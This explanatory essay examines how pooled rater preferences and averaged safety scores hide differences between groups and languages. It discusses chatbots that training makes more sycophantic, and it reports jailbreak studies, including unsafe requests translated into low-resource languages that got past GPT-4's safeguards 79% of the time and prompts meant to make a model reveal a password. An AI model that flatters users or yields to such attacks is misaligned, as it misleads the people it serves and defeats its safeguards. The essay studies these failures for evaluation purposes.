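Suppose 70% of raters always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. A model that always picks A agrees with 70% of judgments overall, including all of those from the larger group and none from the smaller one. A model that picks A 70% of the time, in proportion to the raters, agrees with 58% of judgments (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model therefore maximises agreement by always siding with the majority.

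The pooled data can't show that there are two groups. If every rater picked A 70% of the time, the total would be the same, and the formula would still give A a lead of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85.

Training on these rewards can turn a 70% majority into near unanimity. Developers usually subtract a penalty, scaled by a number β, from the reward to stop the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The best solution multiplies the chatbot's original odds of writing A rather than B by e to the power of (*a* − *b*) ÷ β. If the original chatbot wrote A and B equally often, β = 1 would make it write A 70% of the time. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds would be (7 ÷ 3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

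Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *MaxMin-RLHF*. As in the mixture formula, a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. Its minimum error for a group grows as the group's preferences become more distinct and its share of the ratings shrinks. In one experiment, the majority preferred film reviews with a positive tone and the minority preferred short ones. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored length.

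### Ranking models for a whole population

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure such differences. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 models and rate the responses. Llama 2 7B ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance.

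In HUMAINE, a much larger study of the same question, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). The researchers work for Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. They recruited people in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, then chose a winner or declared a tie on overall quality and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

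The ranking uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, called Bradley-Terry-Davidson, that allows for ties. Let η be model A's advantage over model B in the eyes of a particular rater. Then

probability that A wins = e^η ÷ Z

probability of a tie = ν ÷ Z

probability that B wins = e^(−η) ÷ Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, and ν measures how readily raters declare a tie on the question. With η = 0.5 and ν = 0.22, A would win about two thirds of the time and B about a quarter, with ties in the remaining 9%.

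The advantage η has two parts:

η = (A's skill − B's skill) + (A's adjustment − B's adjustment) ÷ √3

Each model's adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. The statistical model estimates all the skills and adjustments together, and pulls a group's adjustments towards the average when the evidence for a difference is weak.

Petrova and colleagues then use post-stratification to convert results for their participants into estimates for the public. In its simplest form, this method applies the mixture formula, weighting each group by its share of the population instead of the sample. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons among people under 35 and 40% among older people. If each group supplies half of the ratings, the model's pooled win rate is 50%. If only 30% of adults are under 35, the post-stratified rate is 46% (0.3 × 60%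 + 0.7 × 40%). HUMAINE applies this method to skill instead of win rates. It weights each model's average adjustments by census shares and adds them to the model's basic skill. It then calculates how many points the model would score against the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Post-stratification corrects only for the characteristics in the formula, which here do not include gender or education. It also assumes that the participants in each group resemble everyone else in that group. People over 55 who take online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others their age, and reweighting by age would not correct for that.

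Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those over 55.

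Some movement in the rankings is inevitable, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Each group supplied only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have affected all three kinds of group about equally, and the larger shift for age is probably real.

Trust, ethics and safety is the narrower quality most relevant to alignment, and raters declared a tie on it 65% of the time, compared with 10% for overall winner. A tie could mean that both models behaved well or that the conversation gave the rater nothing to judge. The second seems likely for many ties, since 71.5% of conversations were requests for information. Ties also pull scores toward 50%. If a model won 60% of the decisive votes on trust, counting each tie as half a win would reduce its score to 53.5%, and a reader might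 overlook a clear preference among the raters who had one.

### Why demographics barely predict a vote but still move the rankings

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a June 2026 report by the same team, seems to contradict the team's own paper. Across 51 models and 23,707 people, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. Yet models from DeepSeek and the flagship model from Qwen, another Chinese developer, ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

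Both findings can hold because one concerns individual people and the other concerns averages. Suppose a model wins 55% of its comparisons in the US and 45% in the UK, with equal numbers of votes from each. Someone who guessed each vote from the voter's country would be right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The share of the variance in votes that country explains is

(half the gap)² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05² ÷ 0.25 = 1%

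If neighbouring models in the ranking were 2 percentage points apart, a 10-point gap would span about five places. Such a gap is easy to detect with thousands of votes, even though it would not be visible in one person's choices.

The 1% is a limited guide to how people judge because, in Prolific's more detailed account, it refers to how much raters write in their optional comments. The pattern of their ratings is a better measure, such as whether the overall winner also won on every narrower quality. These patterns were almost unrelated to demographic group (about 0.05 on a correlation-like measure from 0 to 1), but they were fairly stable within a person. Someone who had produced a pattern once was, on average, 2.7 times as likely as chance to produce it again.

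Prolific now hopes to explain disagreement with psychological measures, which would also give it a new way to describe the participants it sells access to. But its report weakens the usual case for recruiting by demographics, so commercial interest probably doesn't fully explain the finding.

### The reward for flattery in pooled votes

Prolific also had an AI model score the conversations for sycophancy and other features, and compared the scores with 49,383 decisive votes. With all models pooled, a one-standard-deviation advantage in sycophancy multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.33. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 57%. After Prolific adjusted for the overall strength of each model, the multiplier fell to 1.12, which would raise the chance to only 53%.

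The pooled figure combines the effect of flattery with other differences between the models that flatter more and those that flatter less. As in Simpson's paradox, this mixing distorts the comparison, but here it exaggerates the effect instead of reversing it. For the exaggeration to occur, the more sycophantic models must on average have been stronger for other reasons. Prolific instead attributes it to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but such models would lose more often, and pooling would then make flattery look less rewarding than it is.

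Prolific warns that a developer who trains on the pooled votes would give sycophancy a bonus more than twice its real size. Training can magnify the difference. With the weak penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), an odds ratio of 1.12 would make the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal responses about 3 times as likely, and a ratio of 1.33 about 17 times as likely. A real reward model might exaggerate the bonus less, because it scores the whole response and could learn to reward the qualities that made the stronger models win. Some bonus would remain, since raters preferred the more flattering response even after the adjustment.

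Whether training makes a chatbot more or less sycophantic depends on the responses it tended to write beforehand. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a formal analysis in which training increases sycophancy if responses that endorse the user's view tend to receive higher learned rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a training method that prevents this increase while keeping the model as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce. A leaderboard would not reveal the problem because it shows only relative positions, which might not change if every developer's models became more sycophantic together.

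The raters weren't easily fooled in general. The within-model odds ratio was 1.28 for achieving the user's goal, well above the ratio for flattery, and longer responses were slightly less likely to win.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model can also favour some people's opinions over others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) gave seven open reward models survey questions and their possible answers. Yang converted each model's scores for a question's answers into percentages, as if they described a population's opinions, and compared them with real respondents' answers. The alignment measure runs from 0, for the greatest possible difference, to 1, for identical distributions.

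The choice of reward model affected alignment scores more than the choice of demographic group did. Alignment with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly. On questions from US opinion surveys, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low across models, while Southerners with less formal education ranked high. A developer could therefore switch to a reward model with a much better overall score without changing which groups it served worst.

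The order was much less consistent for some characteristics. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but 0.3 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for US citizenship. The absolute scores also depend partly on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward would make a model's implied opinions more lopsided without changing its preferred answers. A model with fairly even scores will also look closer to a group whose members disagree than to one whose members mostly agree, which may partly explain why people with extreme views ranked low.

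### Raters' backgrounds and judgments of harm

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different raters produce different models. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

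Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 3.4 percentage points lower than training on men's. Liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores 5.0 points higher than conservatives', and white participants' ratings produced scores 4.7 points higher than Black participants'. These differences are modest, and they also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which scored the trained models. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a different judge might have found the models trained on men's ratings no more toxic than those trained on women's.

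The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect than the sex of the raters. The table shows how much training reduced toxicity compared with no training:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

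Part of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having more data. Raters disagreed about 85% of the responses, so the last method discarded most of them. But averaging, like majority voting, gives one rating per response, and it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. That suggests the minority's ratings contained useful information.

For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). People with more experience of online abuse and heavier users of social media gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed them to interact. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27.3%.

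Those percentages also depend on the choice of prompts. Although Li and colleagues favoured borderline cases, their prompts ranged from harmless questions to clearly dangerous requests, and almost everyone would give the harmless questions different ratings from the dangerous requests. If the set contained only borderline prompts, features of the prompts would probably explain less of the variance, and differences between raters would explain more.

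GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's ratings improved much more when it saw that person's past ratings than when it saw averages across raters. It saw ratings of 100 prompts and predicted each person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points with the person's own ratings and about 25 with the averages, which was barely better than the 26 with no examples.

### Average, protect, personalise or doubt

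A developer with limited time could reasonably keep one model for everyone and improve the sample of raters. PRISM supports this approach. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a small panel, let it choose its favourite model, and measured how the wider population had rated that model. Representative panels of 100 generally chose models that the US population rated higher than those chosen by smaller representative panels or by panels of 100 men. One model for everyone is also easier to audit and applies the same standards to all users.

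But a representative average can still fail a minority. The US population as a whole rated the models chosen by panels of 100 white people more highly than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white people were worse off. No model was the favourite of more than 45% of the US participants who saw it alongside three others. In the example of A and B, reweighting would change the outcome only if it made the smaller group a majority.

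Picking a single winner can also discard responses that most people accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. For instance, the year of independence could be 1957, for Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak. For 79% of 107 prompts, a majority of the three raters accepted at least two responses. Raters accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, the figure would have been about 80%. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but not that the answers reflect different cultural perspectives.

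Chakraborty and colleagues would instead protect the worst-off group. Their MaxMin method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each, and trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest group's reward. Suppose response A is worth 10 points to the larger group, which makes up 70% of raters, and nothing to the smaller one, while compromise C is worth 6 points to everyone. Pooling would choose A, with an average of 7 points, and MaxMin would choose C. For a public service that people can't easily avoid, it may be fair to give up one point on average so that the smaller group also benefits.

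*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin's responses suited a minority less as its share of the data shrank, which is when the minority most needs MaxMin's protection. A small group supplies few ratings for learning its preferences. The paper's method addresses this by learning features the groups share, but the developer must still decide which groups deserve protection. The worst-off group could be one that mainly wants flattery, and raising its reward might not help it.

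Personalisation would avoid the compromise. If a chatbot could learn which people prefer A and which prefer B, it could agree with every judgment in both groups. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that this would help minorities without making the majority worse off. The smaller prediction errors for individuals in PluriHarms support part of that argument.

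A chatbot that learns what each person likes may also learn how to flatter or manipulate them. Outsiders would find it harder to audit, since the results of testing one user's version might not apply to another's. Gârbacea proposes personalising tone, format and level of detail while keeping factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. This seems sensible for matters of taste, but it doesn't settle what counts as harmful. Li and colleagues' raters disagreed about that, so someone would still have to combine their judgments into a common rule.

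All three approaches assume that the ratings record real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many may not, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled view. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request. When the same person rated equivalent prompts, 16.7% of pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Experts can be unreliable in a different way, by disagreeing with one another, as clinicians did about a quarter of ChatGPT's responses in mental health conversations.

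Ghafouri and colleagues found that the errors of inconsistent raters did not cancel out, as random errors would be expected to in a large sample. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This is a good reason to report results with and without such raters, but not to assume that the remaining raters are right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency may favour strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

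Asking the same people the same question twice would help show which approach fits. Prolific plans such a study. In the example with a 70% majority for A, two groups with fixed preferences would give the same answers both times. If everyone instead chose A 70% of the time, only 58% would repeat their answer, and the pooled score would not be hiding a minority who prefer B.

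## How safety scores differ between languages

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's traffic is in English, where 0.5% of replies are unsafe, and the other 10% is spread over nine languages, where 5% of replies in each are unsafe. The traffic-weighted unsafe rate is (0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.95%. If every language counts equally, the average is (0.5% + 9 × 5%) ÷ 10 = 4.55%, almost five times as high.

The traffic-weighted rate is the share of all replies that are unsafe. The developer needs it to estimate the number of failures next month. The equal-weight average is the expected failure rate in a language picked at random from the ten. It is more useful for judging whether safety training carries over from English.

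Poor service can improve the traffic-weighted rate by driving users away. If half of the people who use the other nine languages left, the rate would fall to 0.74%. The equal-weight average depends on which languages the tester includes. Adding ten languages in which the model did as well as in English would lower it to about 2.5%.

Reporting the gap between the best- and worst-served languages avoids having to choose weights, but chance inflates the gap, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. If a model failed on exactly 5% of requests in each of ten languages, the gap would still average nearly 7 percentage points on a test with 100 prompts per language.

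### From 79% to smaller gaps

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, and sent them to GPT-4. Sabadin and colleagues report that translation raised the rate at which requests got past the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The 79% includes every request that worked in at least one of several low-resource languages, so it is a best-of-*K* rate, with languages in place of repeated attempts. Requests in Zulu, the most effective single language, worked about 53% of the time.

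A small test from September 2026 found a much narrower gap. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful requests in English and on machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An AI grader judged none of the English answers unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%).

The true English rate could still be about 4% by the rule of three, but the result is good evidence that the grader flagged the other languages more often. Gaikwad's significance test (p = 0.0013) treats all 450 answers as independent, although the same 75 requests appear six times. A calculation that allows for this repetition gives a similar result. If each failure had been equally likely to occur in any of the six languages, the chance that all 35 would be in languages other than English is at most (5/6)³⁵,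 or about 0.17%.

The sample is too small to rank the other languages. Tagalog had five answers labeled unsafe and Swahili and Bengali had eight each, a difference that could easily be chance. No human checked the grader's labels, so it is also unclear whether the answers were really unsafe. A grader that wrongly labeled 9% of safe answers as unsafe in other languages, and none in English, would have produced the same gap for a model that was equally safe in every language.

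The count of zero failures in English also depends on which requests Gaikwad included. Gaikwad dropped 25 requests about copyright from the original set because they measured ability instead of safety. The model reproduced song lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The reason is sensible, but with those requests included, English would have had some failures, and the gap would have been smaller or even reversed.

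Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and suggests that safety training has fixed much of the problem. The two figures come from different models and different requests, and they also count different things. The closest counterpart to the 79% is the share of the 75 requests that failed in at least one of the five languages. That share is between 11% (8 of 75), if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 47% (35 of 75), if no request failed in more than one language. Even 47% is well below 79%, but the improvement may be much smaller than the drop from 79% to 9.3%.

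### The safety institutes' joint exercise

Government AI safety institutes and similar offices have run a larger test with human annotators, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026). Singapore led the test, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Testing ran up to February 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

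The full set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaking attempts, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The jailbreaking prompts were attempts to override the model's instructions, for instance to make it reveal a password. Annotators marked a response as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. The mean acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. The institutes call them Model A and Model B and don't say which is which. Acceptability rates were generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rate.

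The type of harm mattered more than these averages suggest. Both models generally did best on intellectual property and worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. In a separate analysis, Japan's team found that jailbreaking attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. On privacy, however, several languages scored higher than English, the best by about 8 points for Model A and 14 points for Model B.

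The average gap between French and English was about 1 point because differences in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. In French, the models did 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on the jailbreaking prompts. The average would mislead a company that wanted a French chatbot to guard confidential instructions.

The averages also depend on the mix of prompts, which differed between languages. Translators prepared only 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi, none of them jailbreaking attempts. Suppose a model gives acceptable responses to 50% of jailbreaking prompts and 95% of the others. It would score 79% on the full set and 95% on a set without jailbreaking prompts. The institutes warn that the headline figures may exclude languages with partial sets, and that those languages' averages are not comparable with the rest.

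Refusal rates are a poor measure of how acceptable responses are. In French, both models refused about 60% of prompts, but annotators accepted more than 80% of the remaining responses. In Mandarin, the two models refused 44% and 23% of one set of prompts, and 73% and 58% of another. French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi responses tended to avoid a blunt "I cannot", which Vij and colleagues attribute to norms of politeness. A test that counted only explicit refusals would therefore understate the safety of responses in those languages.

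Some acceptable responses were safe only because the model had failed to understand the request. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and some of the responses in Telugu were incomprehensible or had nothing to do with the question. Such replies would be useless to anyone, including a criminal. If the developer improved the model's Telugu without improving its safeguards, the model's safety score could fall.

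### Models that fail most in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes statistically. The researchers, at Stanford University, sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. They used a form of item response theory, which educational testers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

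probability of a safe response = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and

- θ is the model's general robustness;
- δ is the adjustment to that robustness in a particular language;
- β is the difficulty of answering the prompt safely in English;
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language, whatever the prompt;
- τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language;
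- α measures how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α is 1 and θ exceeds β by 3, so the model responds safely in English 95% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.5 and no other adjustment, the probability of a safe response falls to 92%. If the prompt also has τ = 2 in that language, perhaps because of a bad translation, the probability falls to 62%.

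The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ. If every prompt were harder to answer safely in Swahili by the same amount, either γ or τ could account for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they kept τ small unless the data clearly supported a larger effect. The resulting estimates, unlike the raw failure rates, depend partly on these choices.

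On those raw rates, 22 of the 61 configurations failed more often in English than in any of the other nine languages, even low-resource ones such as Swahili and Javanese. These 22 were all 16 of Grok's configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five.

The 61 configurations are only 16 models, run with different settings for how randomly they choose words. English came last for 6 of the 16 models. If the models were equally safe in every language, chance would put English last for one or two of them, so six is still a lot, but several of these models come from the same developer and probably share training methods.

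Across all 16 Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Another AI model checked whether Grok had failed to understand the prompts in the low-resource languages. It found such failures in 2.2% of the responses it checked, and removing those responses changed each rate by less than a percentage point.

English also had the highest failure rate when the researchers pooled all the configurations, but another language might have had the highest rate if fewer of them had been Grok. The other 45 configurations could have been up to 3.4 points safer in English than in Bengali, on average, and the pooled failure rate would still have been higher in English.

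The common claim that safeguards weaken outside English therefore holds for some developers' models but not for others. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. A company can't assume that a model that passes in English is safest in English, or that the language with the least training data is the most dangerous. But a model that does worst in English is not necessarily safe in other languages. Grok's 12.3% in Bengali, its best language, was higher than the all-language average of any configuration from the other four developers.

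The prompts also affected which models did worst in English. On a second dataset, XSafety, the number of configurations that did worst in English was again 22, this time out of 53, but it included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The reversal therefore appears on both datasets, although a particular model may show it on only one. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal, but suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

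### Agreement across twelve languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. The benchmark has 500 prompts in each language, 125 of them harmless, on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's responses to the 12 versions of a prompt all received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

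The share of prompts that receive the same label in every language falls as a test adds languages. Suppose each prompt has a usual label, and the response in each language independently receives that label 84.3% of the time. The chance that all the responses receive it is 36% with six languages, 12.8% with 12 and under 2% with 24. The published figure could therefore come from models that behave in the usual way about five times out of six in every language, or from models that behave identically across languages on an eighth of the prompts and erratically on the rest.

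The grader's mistakes add to the apparent disagreement. Its agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. If a model behaved identically in all 12 languages and the grader chose the right label 90% of the time, the grader would get all 12 labels right for only 28% of prompts (0.9¹²).

Some disagreements also have nothing to do with safety. The grader's instructions defined "safe" to include an appropriate refusal, so the same refusal could be labelled "safe" in Tamil and "refusal" in Urdu. The instructions also counted factual errors as unsafe, which penalises a model for being less accurate in Odia than in Hindi. Responses were limited to 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Many South Asian scripts need more tokens than English for the same content, and a response that was cut off could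 be labelled "ambiguous".

The study collected only one response per prompt in each language, so it can't separate the effect of language from ordinary variation between responses. Asking each question 12 times in one language would provide a baseline. If all 12 labels matched for 40% of prompts, the other 60% would have labels that disagreed without any change of language.

Other results from the same data are easier to interpret. Of the prompts that counted as harmful in English, 63.3% were also labeled harmful in a majority of the languages, a measure that depends much less on the number of languages. A small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, which is a serious failure for Punjabi speakers and is clear without measuring agreement across 12 languages.

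### Translated prompts and locally written ones

All of these tests rely mainly on translation, which sometimes changes the question. Native speakers checked 945 translations for Zhang and colleagues and rated 40 poor or unintelligible. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm one up. Only 43% of responses to the Bengali prompt counted as safe, but some of the "unsafe" ones may have been reasonable answers to a harmless question.

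Such errors affected individual prompts more than the overall results. Differences in translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers thought 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ had lost some meaning for cultural reasons. One asked for a named person's US Social Security number, which would mean little to many people in Bangladesh.

An accurately translated prompt can also describe something legal where its readers live. One of the institutes' prompts was about copying *The Waste Land* by T. S. Eliot. The Cantonese annotator worked in Canada, where the poem had been out of copyright since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help violate copyright.

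Local writers can avoid these problems by using the slang, references and laws that people in their country know. But their prompts may be harder or easier than the English ones, so a difference in failure rates could come from the prompts instead of the model. This makes translated prompts better for comparing languages, though locally written ones give a better estimate of how a model will behave with the people who speak a language. A tester with both sets could use the translated prompts to look for gaps between languages and the local prompts to judge whether the model is safe enough to release in that country.

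*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared literal translations with culturally adapted versions of the same harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers looked inside small open-weight models for a signal associated with refusing harmful English prompts. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the signal that harmful English prompts did. Cultural adaptation strengthened the signal in some cases and weakened it in others. The researchers did not measure the models' answers, so their results can't show how much either version would change a failure rate.

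### Graders that work less well outside English

A grader that misses more failures in one language makes the model look safer there. In the safety institutes' exercise, Japanese annotators and the AI grader each judged 400 responses from each model:

| Japanese responses | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to annotators | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Of these, flagged by the grader | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
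| Acceptable responses wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate according to the grader | 10.3% | 2.8% |

If the grader had caught every failure in English, the first model could have failed twice as often in Japanese as in English and still received about the same score in both. Disagreement across languages most often came from responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grader often marked these as safe because of the warning.

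A low rate of disagreement can hide this problem. For the second model, the grader and the annotators disagreed about whether a response was acceptable in only 19 of 400 cases (4.8%), yet the grader missed 63% of the unacceptable responses. Vij and colleagues report overall disagreement of 18.9% for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin and 8.3% for French. These figures seem to include disagreement about refusals as well as acceptability, because the grader and annotators agreed on acceptability 97% of the time in French. The annotators could also see the grader's verdicts, which may have made them agree with it more often.

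Zhang and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human evaluators almost perfectly in English (0.96 on the scale IndicSafe used) and less well in Bengali and Chinese (both 0.73). It agreed perfectly in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, but for those languages the evaluators relied on Google Translate and may have missed the same nuances as the grader. With only 30 responses per language, some of these differences could also be due to chance.

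Software that screens messages for harm has similar problems. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that looked alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than native speakers. They also warn against reporting only false positives, because a system that works very poorly in a language may flag almost nothing. It would then look very fair to speakers of that language while leaving them unprotected.

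*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for a grader by using answers written in advance. Each prompt, in 38 languages, had a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic reply, and the study measured which one each of six open-weight models assigned a higher probability. In five languages nearly absent from the models' training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the sycophantic reply got the higher probability 11 to 36 percentage points more often than in high-resource languages.

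Two of the models, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, showed almost no gap between high-resource languages and a middle group that included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. But Sarvam-M, which was trained for several Indian languages, had the largest gap of any model in the five least-resourced languages. The method removes grader error, but it depends on the quality of the translated replies. It also measures a model's preference between two prepared replies, and a model writing its own answer in Khmer might produce neither.

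## Reporting practices that reveal subgroup failures

The safety institutes' multilingual exercise reported results by language and by type of harm, which revealed weaknesses that its averages hid. Evaluators could often publish such breakdowns with little extra work, because they already have the data. Other practices require more test cases or have to wait until people have used the model.

### Naming the unit and publishing the counts

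The easiest practice is to state what counts as one case and which cases the rate describes. This keeps readers from comparing a share of users with a share of conversations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports rates of about 2% and states that the unit is a coding session. Its 8,600 sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from the coding agents of Transluce, the organisation that did the study, so readers can see that the sample isn't a random draw from everyone who uses coding agents.

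Gray Swan reports 8.5 million conversations with 147 models across all its public competitions. It bases its 2.8% success rate on 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Every conversation contains at least one message, so the 2.8% must cover only some of the competitions. Multiplying the 2.8% by 8.5 million would confuse messages with conversations and mix two different populations.

Counts let a reader judge how precise a rate is. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attack attempts on the most resistant of 24 models succeeded. If that were 3 successes in 1,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06% to 0.9%. With 300 in 100,000, it would run from 0.27% to 0.34%.

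Counts can also reveal what a score measures. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks about scientific images and runs each task three times. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. It got 103 tasks right in all three runs, which is also 64%, so the score apparently gives no credit for tasks a model gets right only once or twice. GPT-6 Astra got 101 tasks right in all three runs, and a two-task lead could easily be due to chance.

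### Results for each subgroup

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with every model. It would state the model's intended uses, describe the test data, and give results for each relevant group, such as women or older people, and for combinations of groups. The system cards AI companies publish today are much longer documents of the same kind.

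Reporting results by group reveals failures that an average hides. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Carbon led in only three of the eight scientific domains, so a laboratory working in one of the other five might do better with another model. The drawback is that someone must label every case with its group, which may mean collecting sensitive information when the groups are groups of people.

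*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that breaking down results by group involves many choices, including who designs the breakdown, which groups it compares and what data it uses. Two evaluators could both report results by age and still reach different conclusions if one grouped everyone under 18 together and the other separated children from older teenagers.

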